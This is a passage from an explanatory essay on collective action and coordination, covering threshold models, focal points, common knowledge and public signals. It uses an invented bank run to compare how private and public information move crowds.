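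### Opinions people keep to themselves

Thresholds can apply to speaking as well as acting. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold, to avoid the consequences of being honest. Suppose 90 of 100 citizens oppose their government, but each will say so only after 20 others have. Nobody says anything, and the government appears to have unanimous support. If 20 opponents speak out together, the other 70 follow.

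Kuran applied this idea to the Iranian revolution of 1979, and later to the uprisings of 1989 in Eastern Europe. It would explain why they came as a surprise, since people had been discontented for years but each could see only other people's obedience. If he is right, a lack of protest is poor evidence that an influence campaign has failed. The campaign may change private opinions and lower thresholds for a long time before anybody acts.

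Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that nobody can identify preference falsification until after an uprising. Beforehand, a nation of secret dissenters looks the same as a nation of contented citizens, so people can easily use the concept to read their own politics into others' silence.

Sometimes, however, researchers can measure the difference in advance. *Social Norms and Social Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2023) describes a study of Saudi men by Bursztyn and colleagues. Many more of the men thought it acceptable for their female relatives to work outside the home than allowed it, and they underestimated how many other men agreed with them. When the researchers privately told men what the others thought, those men became much more likely to let their own relatives work. Asking such questions about a government would be harder in a country where honest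 answers are dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr explain such gaps with a model in which people want to follow their own convictions but also want to behave like everyone else. In one version, a person chooses her behaviour *a* to make this cost as small as possible:

(1 − α)(a − x)² + α(a − A)²

Here *x* is the behaviour her convictions favour, *A* is the average behaviour of the population, and α is the weight she gives to conformity. She knows how people thought in the past and that her own convictions have changed since, but she doesn't know how much of that change other people share.

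Suppose convictions move by 9 points on average, people give equal weight to conviction and conformity, and they attribute half of any change in their own convictions to a general shift. The average person then expects others' behaviour to move by only 3 points. Her own behaviour moves by 6 points, halfway between the 9 her convictions favour and the 3 she expects of others. Behaviour therefore changes less than people's convictions but more than they expected. The same ordering holds for other values in the model, so forecasters will overestimate a change in behaviour if they ask people what is right and underestimate it if they ask what others will do.

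The lag in the model is temporary, because people learn in the next period how far convictions shifted. Public information shortens it, since each person knows that others have heard the same news (the first step toward what game theorists call common knowledge). A slant in the wording of millions of separate conversations lacks this advantage, because it can change what a reader thinks of the bank without giving her any reason to believe that her neighbours' views have changed too.

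In this model, behaviour changes gradually with conviction, without the sudden jumps in Granovetter's. The models differ because people can wear a mask slightly more often, whereas joining a riot is a yes-or-no choice.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

Experimenters have produced sudden jumps of this kind in small groups. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment in which strangers earned money by agreeing on a name for a face in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began using a different one and would not change it. Groups tended to switch to the new name when confederates made up about a quarter of the group, and to keep the old one when there were fewer.

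In 2021, James Andreoni and colleagues studied a case closer to slowly changing opinion. In their laboratory games, participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, but anyone who abandoned it before the others faced a penalty. A threshold model predicted well which groups would change. Many groups kept the norm even after it had become bad for them, but they were more likely to give it up when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain.

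The size of the minority needed depends on features such as who interacts with whom, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a review by Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), so it is not always a quarter. The review also notes complaints that researchers use the term "tipping point" too freely.

Both experiments suggest that small differences in pressure can decide whether a whole group changes. They provide less evidence on whether diffuse influence could produce that change. Centola's confederates all pushed the same new name because the researchers had told them to. If each had invented a different name, they would probably have had much less effect. Participants also lost only a little money for using the wrong name, whereas a striker can lose her job.

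### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

All of these models assume that a person is more willing to act when more people are already acting. This holds in a bank run because every withdrawal leaves less cash for those who wait. It is less obvious in a protest, where a larger crowd may offer more protection but also makes any one person's presence less necessary.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as strategic games*, tested the assumption among students in Hong Kong during the city's antiauthoritarian movement. They asked the students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest and how many others they thought would go, and offered rewards to encourage careful answers. The day before the protest, they gave a randomly chosen group truthful information about other people's plans. Some of these students learned that they had underestimated how many people planned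 to go, and others that they had overestimated.

Students became less likely to attend when they raised their estimate of the turnout and more likely when they lowered it. Economists call actions of this kind strategic substitutes. *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (2017), a working paper on the same experiment, reports consistent evidence of this pattern.

If people respond this way, a change in opinion has a small effect on turnout, but one that is much easier to predict than in the picket example. Imagine 100 people, each of whom will attend a protest unless too many others are going. One stays at home if she expects at least one other person to attend, another if she expects at least two, and so on. If they predict the turnout correctly, about half of them will go. A campaign that makes everyone slightly keener, so that each tolerates one more person in the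 crowd, adds about half a person to the turnout, because each newcomer makes others feel less needed. There is no cascade or sudden jump in turnout.

One experiment on one movement can't show that protests generally work this way. The students also received a forecast, which differs from seeing a crowd or hearing that friends are in it. Someone might decide to skip a march she expects to be large but still join it when it passes her door. Still, the finding casts serious doubt on the assumption that news of wide support will bring people out.

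In a related experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used indirect incentives to get a randomly chosen group of Hong Kong university students to attend a protest. Those students were also more likely to attend a protest a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Getting people to act once may therefore increase later turnout more than improving their opinion of the cause, at least in a movement that keeps holding protests.

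### What the models leave out

Slee, who presents his essay as an amateur's reflections, thinks cascade models became popular partly because they are easy to simulate. Modellers tend to leave out organisations, shared identity, symbols and trust, which historians and sociologists have found important in real uprisings, because these are harder to represent on a computer than thresholds and links between people. He also doubts that a lack of information is usually what holds people back under authoritarian governments.

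Slee is particularly sceptical of the idea that there is safety in numbers, which both Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann built into their accounts of 1989. A government can ignore a small protest but may feel obliged to crush a large one. As he says, Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. He suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more.

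Defenders of threshold models can accept much of this. Granovetter explicitly took people's preferences as given. A union's promise of strike pay lowers its members' thresholds, as does their loyalty to one another, and the model shows what follows from those lower thresholds. The model can also represent an organisation as a committed group that acts first, or as friendships that give some people's behaviour extra weight. And if people join large protests because large protests matter more, they still have thresholds, but for a different reason.

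The problem with this defence is that if anything can change a threshold, the model can be made to fit almost any outcome once the outcome is known. A fair test would measure people's thresholds before the event. This is feasible in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but very difficult in a city on the eve of a riot. Until someone does this for real uprisings, the models are better evidence of what could happen than of what actually happened.

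Slee's point about symbols is harder to answer. Protesters often choose a day or a building because of what it means to them, as when East Germans demonstrated on their state's 40th anniversary. The people in Granovetter's model don't have to make such a choice, because they are already in the square with only one riot to join or stay out of. By contrast, the customers of six equally unpopular banks would first have to agree on which one to picket.

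## How do people settle on the same target?

Suppose 100 customers of six equally unpopular banks would all like to picket one of them. They don't mind which, but if they split evenly, each picket will have 16 or 17 people and achieve nothing, so they all need to turn up at the same place. They are playing a coordination game, like the two drivers on the narrow road, but with six equilibria instead of two.

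Making everyone angrier with banks in general leaves all six equilibria in place, and so does telling a customer exactly how the others feel. She learns that the other 99 want to choose the same bank as her, but not which bank they will choose. A leader or a short meeting could settle on a bank in minutes. Without either, the customers have to guess, and if they guess at random, any two of them have a one in six chance of choosing the same bank.

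### Meeting in New York

People can often settle on the same target without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described puzzles he had tried on an informal sample of people. In the best known, you have to meet someone in New York City on a certain day, but you haven't agreed on a place or an hour, and neither of you can contact the other. More than half of the sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

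Schelling's respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central. Travellers from New Jersey might well have chosen somewhere else. The respondents seem to have chosen Grand Central partly because of an experience they shared and could assume they shared.

Schelling called an option like Grand Central a focal point. People converge on it without communicating because each expects it to stand out to the others. Each person has to work out, in Schelling's words, "what the other expects him to be expected to do". A focal point doesn't have to be a pleasant or convenient place to meet.

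His sample had no comparison group, so Grand Central might have been the first place that came to mind whether or not people were thinking about a partner. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, included a comparison group. They asked one group of people to write down any flower, any colour and so on, and another group to answer the same questions while trying to match an unknown partner. About a third of the first group named the rose, compared with about two-thirds of those trying to match. People who could write any colour most often wrote blue, but most of those trying to match wrote red, so they were evidently doing more than naming whatever they liked best.

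### Two ways of finding the obvious answer

One explanation is that people reason in steps about what will stand out to others. Economists call this level-k reasoning, and cognitive hierarchy theory is a closely related version. A level-0 player picks whatever catches her eye. A level-1 player expects her partner to do that and chooses accordingly, a level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, and so on. If most people trying to name the same flower think that roses come to mind first, they will write "rose" even if they prefer tulips.

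In the other explanation, team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" and looks for a rule that would lead both partners to the same answer if both followed it. "Choose the odd one out" is such a rule, and it works even if neither partner would otherwise have considered the odd one.

The theories disagree when the odd one out is obscure. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran one experiment that supported team reasoning and another that supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Participants in the Netherlands saw a list of Mannheim and four capitals, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17 per cent said Mannheim when guessing which city someone else had freely picked, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match a partner, which is hard to explain unless many of them were looking for the odd one out. In England, where the list was Calais, Berlin,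 Paris, Prague and Rome, 51 per cent guessed that another person had picked Paris, and 61 per cent chose it when trying to match. The English participants seem to have looked for the most famous city and ignored Calais, the only one on their list that isn't a capital.

Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, since most people in each place had found a common way of solving the problem. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are less impressed. They offered students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. When the cards read James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent of the students chose the Chinese city over the two little-known presidents. When the cards read Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, the choices split 33, 29 and 38 per cent. Two players paired at random would have matched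 about 47 per cent of the time in the first game and 33 per cent in the second, which is no better than if they had chosen cards at random.

The students could see that Shanghai was different. In a separate version where they were told to look for the different card, 92 per cent chose it. But they didn't use this difference when the other names were famous too. Even fewer, 22 per cent, chose Tianjin when it appeared beside Lincoln and Washington.

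The two kinds of reasoning suggest different ways to direct a crowd towards one bank. Mentioning that bank more often than the others helps if people follow fame, while giving it a unique description helps if they look for the odd one out. The San Diego results suggest that a distinctive description will be least useful when several banks are already notorious.

### A difference of four cents

In all these games, the players had no reason to care which option they matched on. Schelling thought focal points would also work when people wanted somewhat different things, because their need to agree would outweigh their disagreement and they would have to accept whatever signal was available.

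Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to choose between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building for an imaginary meeting in Chicago. When both players would get the same amount for meeting at either place, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. Two such players would meet 82 per cent of the time. In another version, one player would get $100 and the other $101 for meeting at the Sears Tower, with the amounts reversed at the AT&T Building. Only 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If that share was the same in both roles, two players would meet 52 per cent of the time, little more often than if they had tossed coins.

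In a simpler game, Crawford and colleagues asked players to choose between X and Y. With equal payoffs, the expected rate of matching was 64 per cent. It fell to 38 per cent when each player stood to gain 2 per cent more from one letter and their partner 2 per cent more from the other. That is worse than chance, so partners must have been systematically choosing different letters. Partners match only when one holds out for the letter that pays them more and the other gives way, so they fail to match if both hold out or both give way.

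van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the game with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg and found a way to see their reasoning. Each student sent a teammate a suggested choice and a message arguing for it. Both then made a final decision, and a computer picked one of the two at random as the team's choice. The message was a student's only chance to persuade the teammate, which gave students a reason to explain their thinking in full. With equal payoffs, the expected rate of matching was 93 per cent. With a difference worth four cents, it was 49 per cent, and it stayed there even when one letter paid twice as much as the other.

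Research assistants identified the messages that might contain at least one step of reasoning about other players. With equal payoffs, the writer assumed in 49 of 56 such messages that one of the letters would attract people, nearly always X. With the four-cent difference, the writer assumed this in only 9 of 92 messages, and in 70 assumed that people would go for the higher payoff. One student thought that four cents wasn't worth fighting over and that the other team would agree and give way, so the student's own team should take the better-paid letter.

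Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people more likely to match on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but had no effect when they were unequal. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) found that, in games with three options, people were more likely to reason as a team when the best outcome for the pair also gave them more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

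These results suggest that it would be hard to unite real customers behind a label. A customer overcharged by one bank would rather picket that bank than the one that refused her neighbour a mortgage, and she probably cares about the difference more than the students cared about four cents. But the experiments paired strangers and gave them options that each favoured one player over the other by the same amount. In a crowd, most people may have no strong preference between targets, or most may prefer the same one. The players also had only one attempt and couldn't see anyone else's choice, whereas a customer who finds nobody picketing one bank can try the next.

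Another game in the replication shows how easily a second label can spoil a focal point. Players chose among three slices of a pie, one of which had a different colour and position. In the original experiment, 94 per cent chose the odd slice when all three paid the same. Van Elten and Penczynski had to add a symbol to each slice for technical reasons, and one was a dollar sign. Only 55 per cent of their students chose the odd slice, and 37 per cent chose the dollar sign. The expected rate of matching was 44 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in the original. The dollar sign may not fully explain the drop, because the two experiments differed in other ways and few students wrote that the sign had anything to do with money.

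### Ten possible targets

Some arithmetic shows how far ahead of its rivals a target has to be. Suppose there are ten banks, and everyone independently goes to whichever comes to mind. If all ten are equally salient, each attracts 10 per cent of people, and two people match 10 per cent of the time. If one bank attracts a share *p* and the other nine divide the rest equally, the chance that two people match is

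*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9

The first term is the chance that both choose the leading bank, and the second is the chance that both choose the same bank from among the others.

| Share who choose the leading bank | Chance that two people match | People at the leading bank, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 11% | 200 |
| 40% | 20% | 400 |
| 60% | 38% | 600 |
| 80% | 64% | 800 |

Doubling a bank's salience from 10 to 20 per cent barely raises the chance that two people will end up at the same bank. Matches become slightly more common at that bank but rarer at the other nine. A campaign that doubled the attention given to one bank would look like a failure by this measure.

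The last column is less reassuring for the bank. In the invented town, a bank can pay 200 depositors in a day. If all 1,000 go out to withdraw on the same morning and the leading bank draws an average of 20 per cent of them, about 200 will go there. The exact number will vary by chance, and a little under half the time it will exceed 200 and the bank will fail. A modest lead can therefore be enough when an outcome needs only a fifth of the crowd, even though two depositors picked at random would still be very unlikely to go to the same bank.

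The table also assumes that people choose without considering what others will choose. Suppose the leading bank comes to mind first for 20 per cent of people, but half of the town knows it is the most likely to come to mind and goes there regardless of their own first thought. The leading bank then gets all of that half and 20 per cent of the other half, which makes 60 per cent of the town. The chance that two people choose the same bank rises from 11 to 38 per cent.

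People who reason this way hardly care how large the original lead is. If one bank came to mind for 11 per cent of people and each of the others for just under 10, they would go to the first, provided they knew it was ahead. By contrast, making someone think slightly worse of a bank has a small effect on her own evaluation and none on other people unless they find out. This is why words influence a crowd most through labels. A word that makes one option stand out can affect even people whose own opinions it doesn't change, because they expect it to affect others.

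But people have to know which option is ahead, and a small lead is hard to see. Suppose only 30 per cent of the people who reason a step further identify the leading bank correctly, and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The leading bank then gets 25 per cent of the town, and two people match 12.5 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than if nobody had considered what others would choose. The students choosing between Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai were in a similar position, since each could do this and still find no clear favourite.

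### Rival movements

In the cases so far, everyone chooses once and at the same time. Real movements grow side by side and compete for people. *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, January 2026) extends Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join once enough others have, to competing movements.

Everyone in their model starts alone. A person who is still alone comes across a group at random, which may be just one other person, and joins if the group is at least as large as her threshold. She can belong to only one group and can never leave it. In a population of *N* people, the share with a threshold of *k* or less is

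(*k*/*N*)^γ

The exponent γ measures how reluctant people are to join small groups. When it is 0, everyone will join a group of any size. When it is 1, thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to *N*. When it is 2, only a quarter of people would join a group containing half the population.

Ishikawa and Fontanari first gave each person a fixed threshold. When γ is 0, people pair off with whomever they meet, and everyone ends up in a group of usually two, three or four. Some reluctance helps a large movement to form, because people who turn down small groups remain available to the largest one. For simulations of 64,000 people, the fitted curve puts the largest group at about 58 per cent of the population when γ is 0.3, 86 per cent when it is 0.5 and 99 per cent when it is 0.7. The largest group peaks when γ is just below 1 and then collapses. When γ is 1, the largest group has only about 100 people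 and almost everyone else is still alone, because too few people will join a group while it is small.

They then made thresholds fluid, so that a person draws a new one each time she considers joining. Nobody is permanently stubborn in this version, and everyone eventually joins something. Reluctance has almost the opposite effect here. When γ is below about 1.5, small groups form faster than any one group can pull ahead, and the population stays divided among them. Above 1.5, a group twice as large as another is much more than twice as likely to gain each new member, so a slight early lead grows until one movement includes nearly everyone.

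| Reluctance (γ) | Fixed thresholds | Fluid thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone in tiny groups | Everyone in tiny groups |
| 0.7 | One movement with nearly everyone | Many small groups |
| 1 | Nearly everyone alone | Many small groups, about three people on average |
| 2 | Nearly everyone alone | One dominant movement |

The dominance in the bottom right-hand corner is complete only in an infinitely large population. For a million people, the largest movement's share on the fitted curve is about 69 per cent.

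Ishikawa and Fontanari consider fixed thresholds more realistic in general, since a person's job and temperament don't change from one day to the next. They suggest fluid thresholds may describe social media better, because whether someone responds to a post can depend on their mood, how the post is framed and what they saw just before it. The difference matters when a government makes protest harder. With fixed thresholds, this may end the protests altogether, but if people were scattered among many causes, it may drive them into one.

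A persuader who makes people more willing to join a movement without specifying which one could leave them more divided. With fixed thresholds, lowering γ from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the largest movement from 99 to 58 per cent of the population.

The groups in the model differ only in size, so which one wins depends on chance. If a memorable name drew the first few picketers to one bank, that might be enough to determine where everyone else went, at least in conditions where a single movement takes over. Ishikawa and Fontanari did not test this. The people in their model have no friends to follow, no preference between causes, and no way to change groups. Real customers can leave a small picket for a bigger one across the street, which would probably help the bigger one win.

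## How do people come to act at the same moment?

Customers who have settled on the same bank still have to turn up on the same day. Schelling told people the date of their meeting in New York, but the customers have to guess the day, and few days of the year stand out as clearly as noon does among the hours. Even a customer who guesses correctly will stay at home if she doubts that the others will come. She needs a reason to think they have the same day in mind and expect her to have it in mind too.

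### Knowing that others know

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student tells the whole class that the instructor will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on.

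Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give this a notation. If φ is a fact, Eφ means that everyone in the group knows it, EEφ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge, Cφ, is the whole endless list:

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on

Other writers use "shared knowledge" for a list that stops somewhere.

A puzzle about muddy children shows why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both already know that at least one child is muddy. Their father announces this, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from the announcement that he was the muddy one, and said yes. Since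 he said no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time.

Without the announcement, Alice and Bob could go on saying no forever. Bob would say no even if he saw no mud, so Alice would learn nothing from his answer. Halpern and Moses add that if the father had secretly taken each child aside and told them the same thing, it "would have been of no help at all".

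### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will.

General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack yet. General B understands this and sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. But B can't tell whether it did, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So A must confirm the confirmation, and then he doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is still missing.

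Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other must attack whether or not he receives it. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a smaller number would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later paper, restates the theorem: any plan that meets the generals' requirements guarantees that neither ever attacks. This holds even if every message gets through.

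*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that players can end up in the generals' position even if they are willing to take a sensible gamble instead of insisting on certainty. In a version with simple numbers, each general gains 1 if they attack a weak enemy together, loses 2 if he attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy, and gets 0 if he stays in camp. The enemy is weak on one night in three, and only General A can see whether it is. When it is, A's computer automatically emails B's, which confirms, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost, so the computers send an average of 100 between them. Each general then sees how many his own computer sent.

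If B has received nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so he stays in camp. If A's machine has sent one message and had no reply, either the message was lost (a 1 per cent chance) or it arrived and B's reply was lost (a 0.99 per cent chance). The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, and in that case B is staying in camp. Even if B would otherwise attack, A can expect to lose about half a point by attacking, so he stays in camp too. It is then unsafe for B to attack after sending a single reply, because he faces the same odds about whether A received it. The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. A general whose machine has sent 50 messages knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other general knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, but he still should not attack.

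Confirmations make the attack harder to coordinate. If the system allowed only one message and no replies, A could be 99 per cent sure that B had received it, and both could sensibly attack. But if A expects a reply and none comes, A has reason to doubt that B received the message.

### Confident enough

Real people never have the certainty that the generals wanted. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, in which everyone gives the fact a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on. In practice, one need not check every level, because it is enough to find an event that people seldom miss and from which they can tell that few others missed it.

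Suppose someone lights a fire on a third hill whenever the enemy is weak, and each general independently has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it through the fog. A general who sees the fire is 95 per cent sure that the other has seen it. With the payoffs above, he needs to be only 67 per cent sure that the other will attack. If both follow the rule "attack if you see the fire", they attack together on about 90 per cent of the nights when it burns. On nearly 10 per cent, one of them attacks alone, but the payoffs make that risk worth taking. The generals never manage this with the emails, because at some point in the chain each general's confidence drops to about 50 per cent.

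The fire works because it informs both generals in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a 2003 paper on Rubinstein's game, adds a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, and they can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. The abstract of *Faulty Communication* extends the failure to coordinate to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all together. A town that held meetings in every district but never met as a whole might have the same difficulty.

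How reliable a signal must be depends on what people have to lose. The worker who needed to be more than 90 per cent sure that the others would strike needs a signal that hardly anyone could miss. A depositor in the invented town will withdraw if they think the chance of a run is better than one in five, so a rumour that half the town has heard might be enough.

### Rituals, loudspeakers and the Super Bowl

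In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that public ceremonies give people this kind of confidence. A coronation or a rally conveys a message and also lets each member of the audience see that the others are receiving it. Chwe uses this idea to explain details of ritual that seem to have little to do with the message. When people sit in a circle facing inwards, each can see that the rest are paying attention. When a speaker repeats a phrase, listeners know that anyone who missed it the first time has probably heard it by now. Chwe also observes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication.

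His commercial evidence comes from television. Most advertisements during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, are for goods that people want more if others have them too. Advertising on popular programmes also costs more per viewer, and sellers of such goods are willing to pay the premium. That fits the theory, since someone watching a popular programme knows that many others are watching. But advertisers may have other reasons to pay for a famous slot, such as prestige.

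*Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a more direct comparison, a field study by Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, using a radio-style soap opera against violence towards women. Villagers who heard it on a CD player at home showed no significant change in attitude, but attitudes did change when it was broadcast over the village loudspeaker or played at community meetings. The words were the same, so the difference suggests that the audience mattered. However, the study covered only one village, and people may have discussed the programme more after hearing it together. It also measured attitudes rather than a joint act.

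Chwe's example of footbinding in China, taken from the political scientist Gerry Mackie, does involve action. Parents bound their daughters' feet because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry. Reform societies had members pledge publicly that they would neither bind their daughters' feet nor let their sons marry women with bound feet. After more than 1,000 years, the practice collapsed within a generation. The pledge made the new rule common knowledge, but it also gave women with unbound feet men they could marry, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from publicity alone.

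### What people do with a loudspeaker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, used an online game to separate the levels of knowledge. Participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the butcher made hot dogs. The researchers varied how the players learned that hot dogs would pay well that day.

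| How the news arrived | What the player knew | Share who tried to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger, privately | The price, but not whether her partner had heard it | 10–15% |
| Messenger, with some word about the partner | The price and that her partner knew it; in one version, also that her partner knew she knew | About 50% |
| Loudspeaker | The price, and that both had heard it publicly | 85–90% |

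The ranges reflect two rounded accounts of the results, Thomas's in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) and another in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Thomas added that cooperation under private knowledge stayed at around 15 per cent even when the researchers varied the payouts. By the formula for the depositors, a bigger reward should have led more people to cooperate, so the players were probably not weighing probabilities very carefully.

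If the 1,000 depositors behaved like these players, between 100 and 150 would come to the bank after hearing the news privately, fewer than the 200 it can pay. After a loudspeaker announcement, 850 or more would come. The comparison is only illustrative, because the players risked very little and the game fixed their partner, their joint project and the moment of decision in advance.

The players who heard the loudspeaker could not have held an endless list of thoughts about other people's thoughts. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people have an intuitive sense of when something is publicly obvious. They must be able to see the event and also see that others can see it. Residents who each peep through their curtains at a vandal in the courtyard have only private knowledge of what he did.

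In one of the study's stories, two neighbours, Edward and Sally, are gardening together when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and says that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she has heard. The 60 participants rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the crash was public, they were on average 88 per cent certain that he believed it had happened, and still 73 per cent certain that he held a belief with six layers of "she knows that I know".

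The researchers then showed them a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. After the public crash, 63 per cent said yes, compared with 23 per cent when only Sally knew the whole story. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. The figures were 90 per cent when the guards were in plain view of each other and 18 per cent when neither could see the other.

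The samples were small, and the participants were judging fictional characters, with nothing at risk themselves. But the minority who answered wrongly are interesting because they credited people with knowledge of one another that those people could not have had. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the second study, and the third caught it.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes a more serious form of this mistake. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before nine, they do best to meet in the canteen. If either arrives at nine or later, both should go to their offices. They can't communicate, and they face a large penalty if they go to different places.

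Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't tell whether her colleague came at 8:40 or will come at 9:00, so going to the canteen is risky. It is therefore also risky for someone who arrives at 8:40, because her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and face that uncertainty. The same reasoning extends to 8:30 and back to the start of the morning. The only way to rule out a mismatch is for both to go to the office every day, which would have left each player with $9.80 of a $10 bonus.

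Almost nobody did this. The 680 online players kept $2.36 on average. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time, but when one player arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. When asked afterwards for a safe time to go to the canteen, fewer than 4 per cent of participants correctly answered that there wasn't one.

The theorem about the generals is a poor forecast of what people will do, because they attempt joint action with much less than common knowledge and sometimes succeed. A crowd without common knowledge might attempt a bank run and botch it, rather than not attempt one. But the canteen players knew the rules, the place, the day and the two possible times their colleague could have arrived, whereas someone who has read "aggressive" many times knows nothing comparable about the other depositors.

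### Equally accurate news, public or private

A loudspeaker may also seem more trustworthy than a messenger, so isolating the effect of publicity requires comparing a public report with an equally reliable private one. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made this comparison in theory in their work on global games, which are coordination games where each player has her own slightly inaccurate information about the underlying situation.

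In a simple model of theirs from 2002, applied here to a bank, each depositor decides how much to withdraw. She wants the amount to fit how weak the bank really is and also to be close to what others withdraw. She has a newspaper report that everyone reads and a private tip. Both are equally accurate, with unrelated errors. If she cared only about the facts, she would give them equal weight. But the newspaper also helps her predict the other depositors, because they have read it too, and they lean on it for the same reason. If *r* is the weight she puts on matching others, on a scale from 0 to 1, the newspaper's share of her attention is

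1/(2 − *r*)

and the tip gets the rest. The table shows what happens to average withdrawals if one of the two sources is too gloomy by 9 points.

| Weight on matching others | Newspaper 9 points too gloomy | Everyone's private tip 9 points too gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| 0.5 | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | +8.2 | +0.8 |

Only the right-hand column resembles lexical steering. Ordinary errors in private tips cancel out across a large crowd, but an error that tilts everyone's tips the same way does not, and it raises withdrawals even though nobody knows about it. Its effect shrinks as people care more about matching others. When they care about little else, a public error has ten times the effect of this shared error in private tips.

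Withdrawals change smoothly in this model, so the exact ratios would not carry over to a yes-or-no choice such as joining a strike.

### What makes an event a trigger

A trigger event is a publicly visible event that prompts many people to act at the same time. Suppose the Sunday evening news in the invented town shows the bank with its shutters half down. Of the 1,000 depositors, 600 are watching, and everyone knows that about that many usually do. A viewer can't tell how worried her neighbours are, but she knows that several hundred of them have seen the picture. If just over a third of those 600 come to the counter together, the bank will run out of cash. She had put the chance of a run at one in ten, and she will withdraw her money if the picture raises her estimate above one in five. Nobody on the programme suggests a time, but the earliest anyone can get to the counter is nine on Monday,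 when the bank next opens.

The same picture would have much less effect in an anonymous letter. If 600 depositors each opened one that Sunday, they would all see the shutters on the same day, but each could think she was the only one who had. The picture would also have less effect in a documentary that 600 people watched at home over a year, about 12 a week, because they would have no particular Monday on which to act. Enough people have to see a trigger and know that the others have seen it, and it has to be tied to a particular date.

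A public signal can synchronize people without carrying an argument or even being about the bank. De Freitas and colleagues mention corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any beliefs about one another. People can do something similar if each has planned to act at the same signal, such as the noon whistle. But a depositor who fears going alone has little reason to make such a plan unless she thinks others have made it too.

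Publicity can also reduce turnout, as it did among the Hong Kong students who learned that they had underestimated how many others would take part. Common knowledge brings people out only if they would rather act with others than alone.

### A million private conversations

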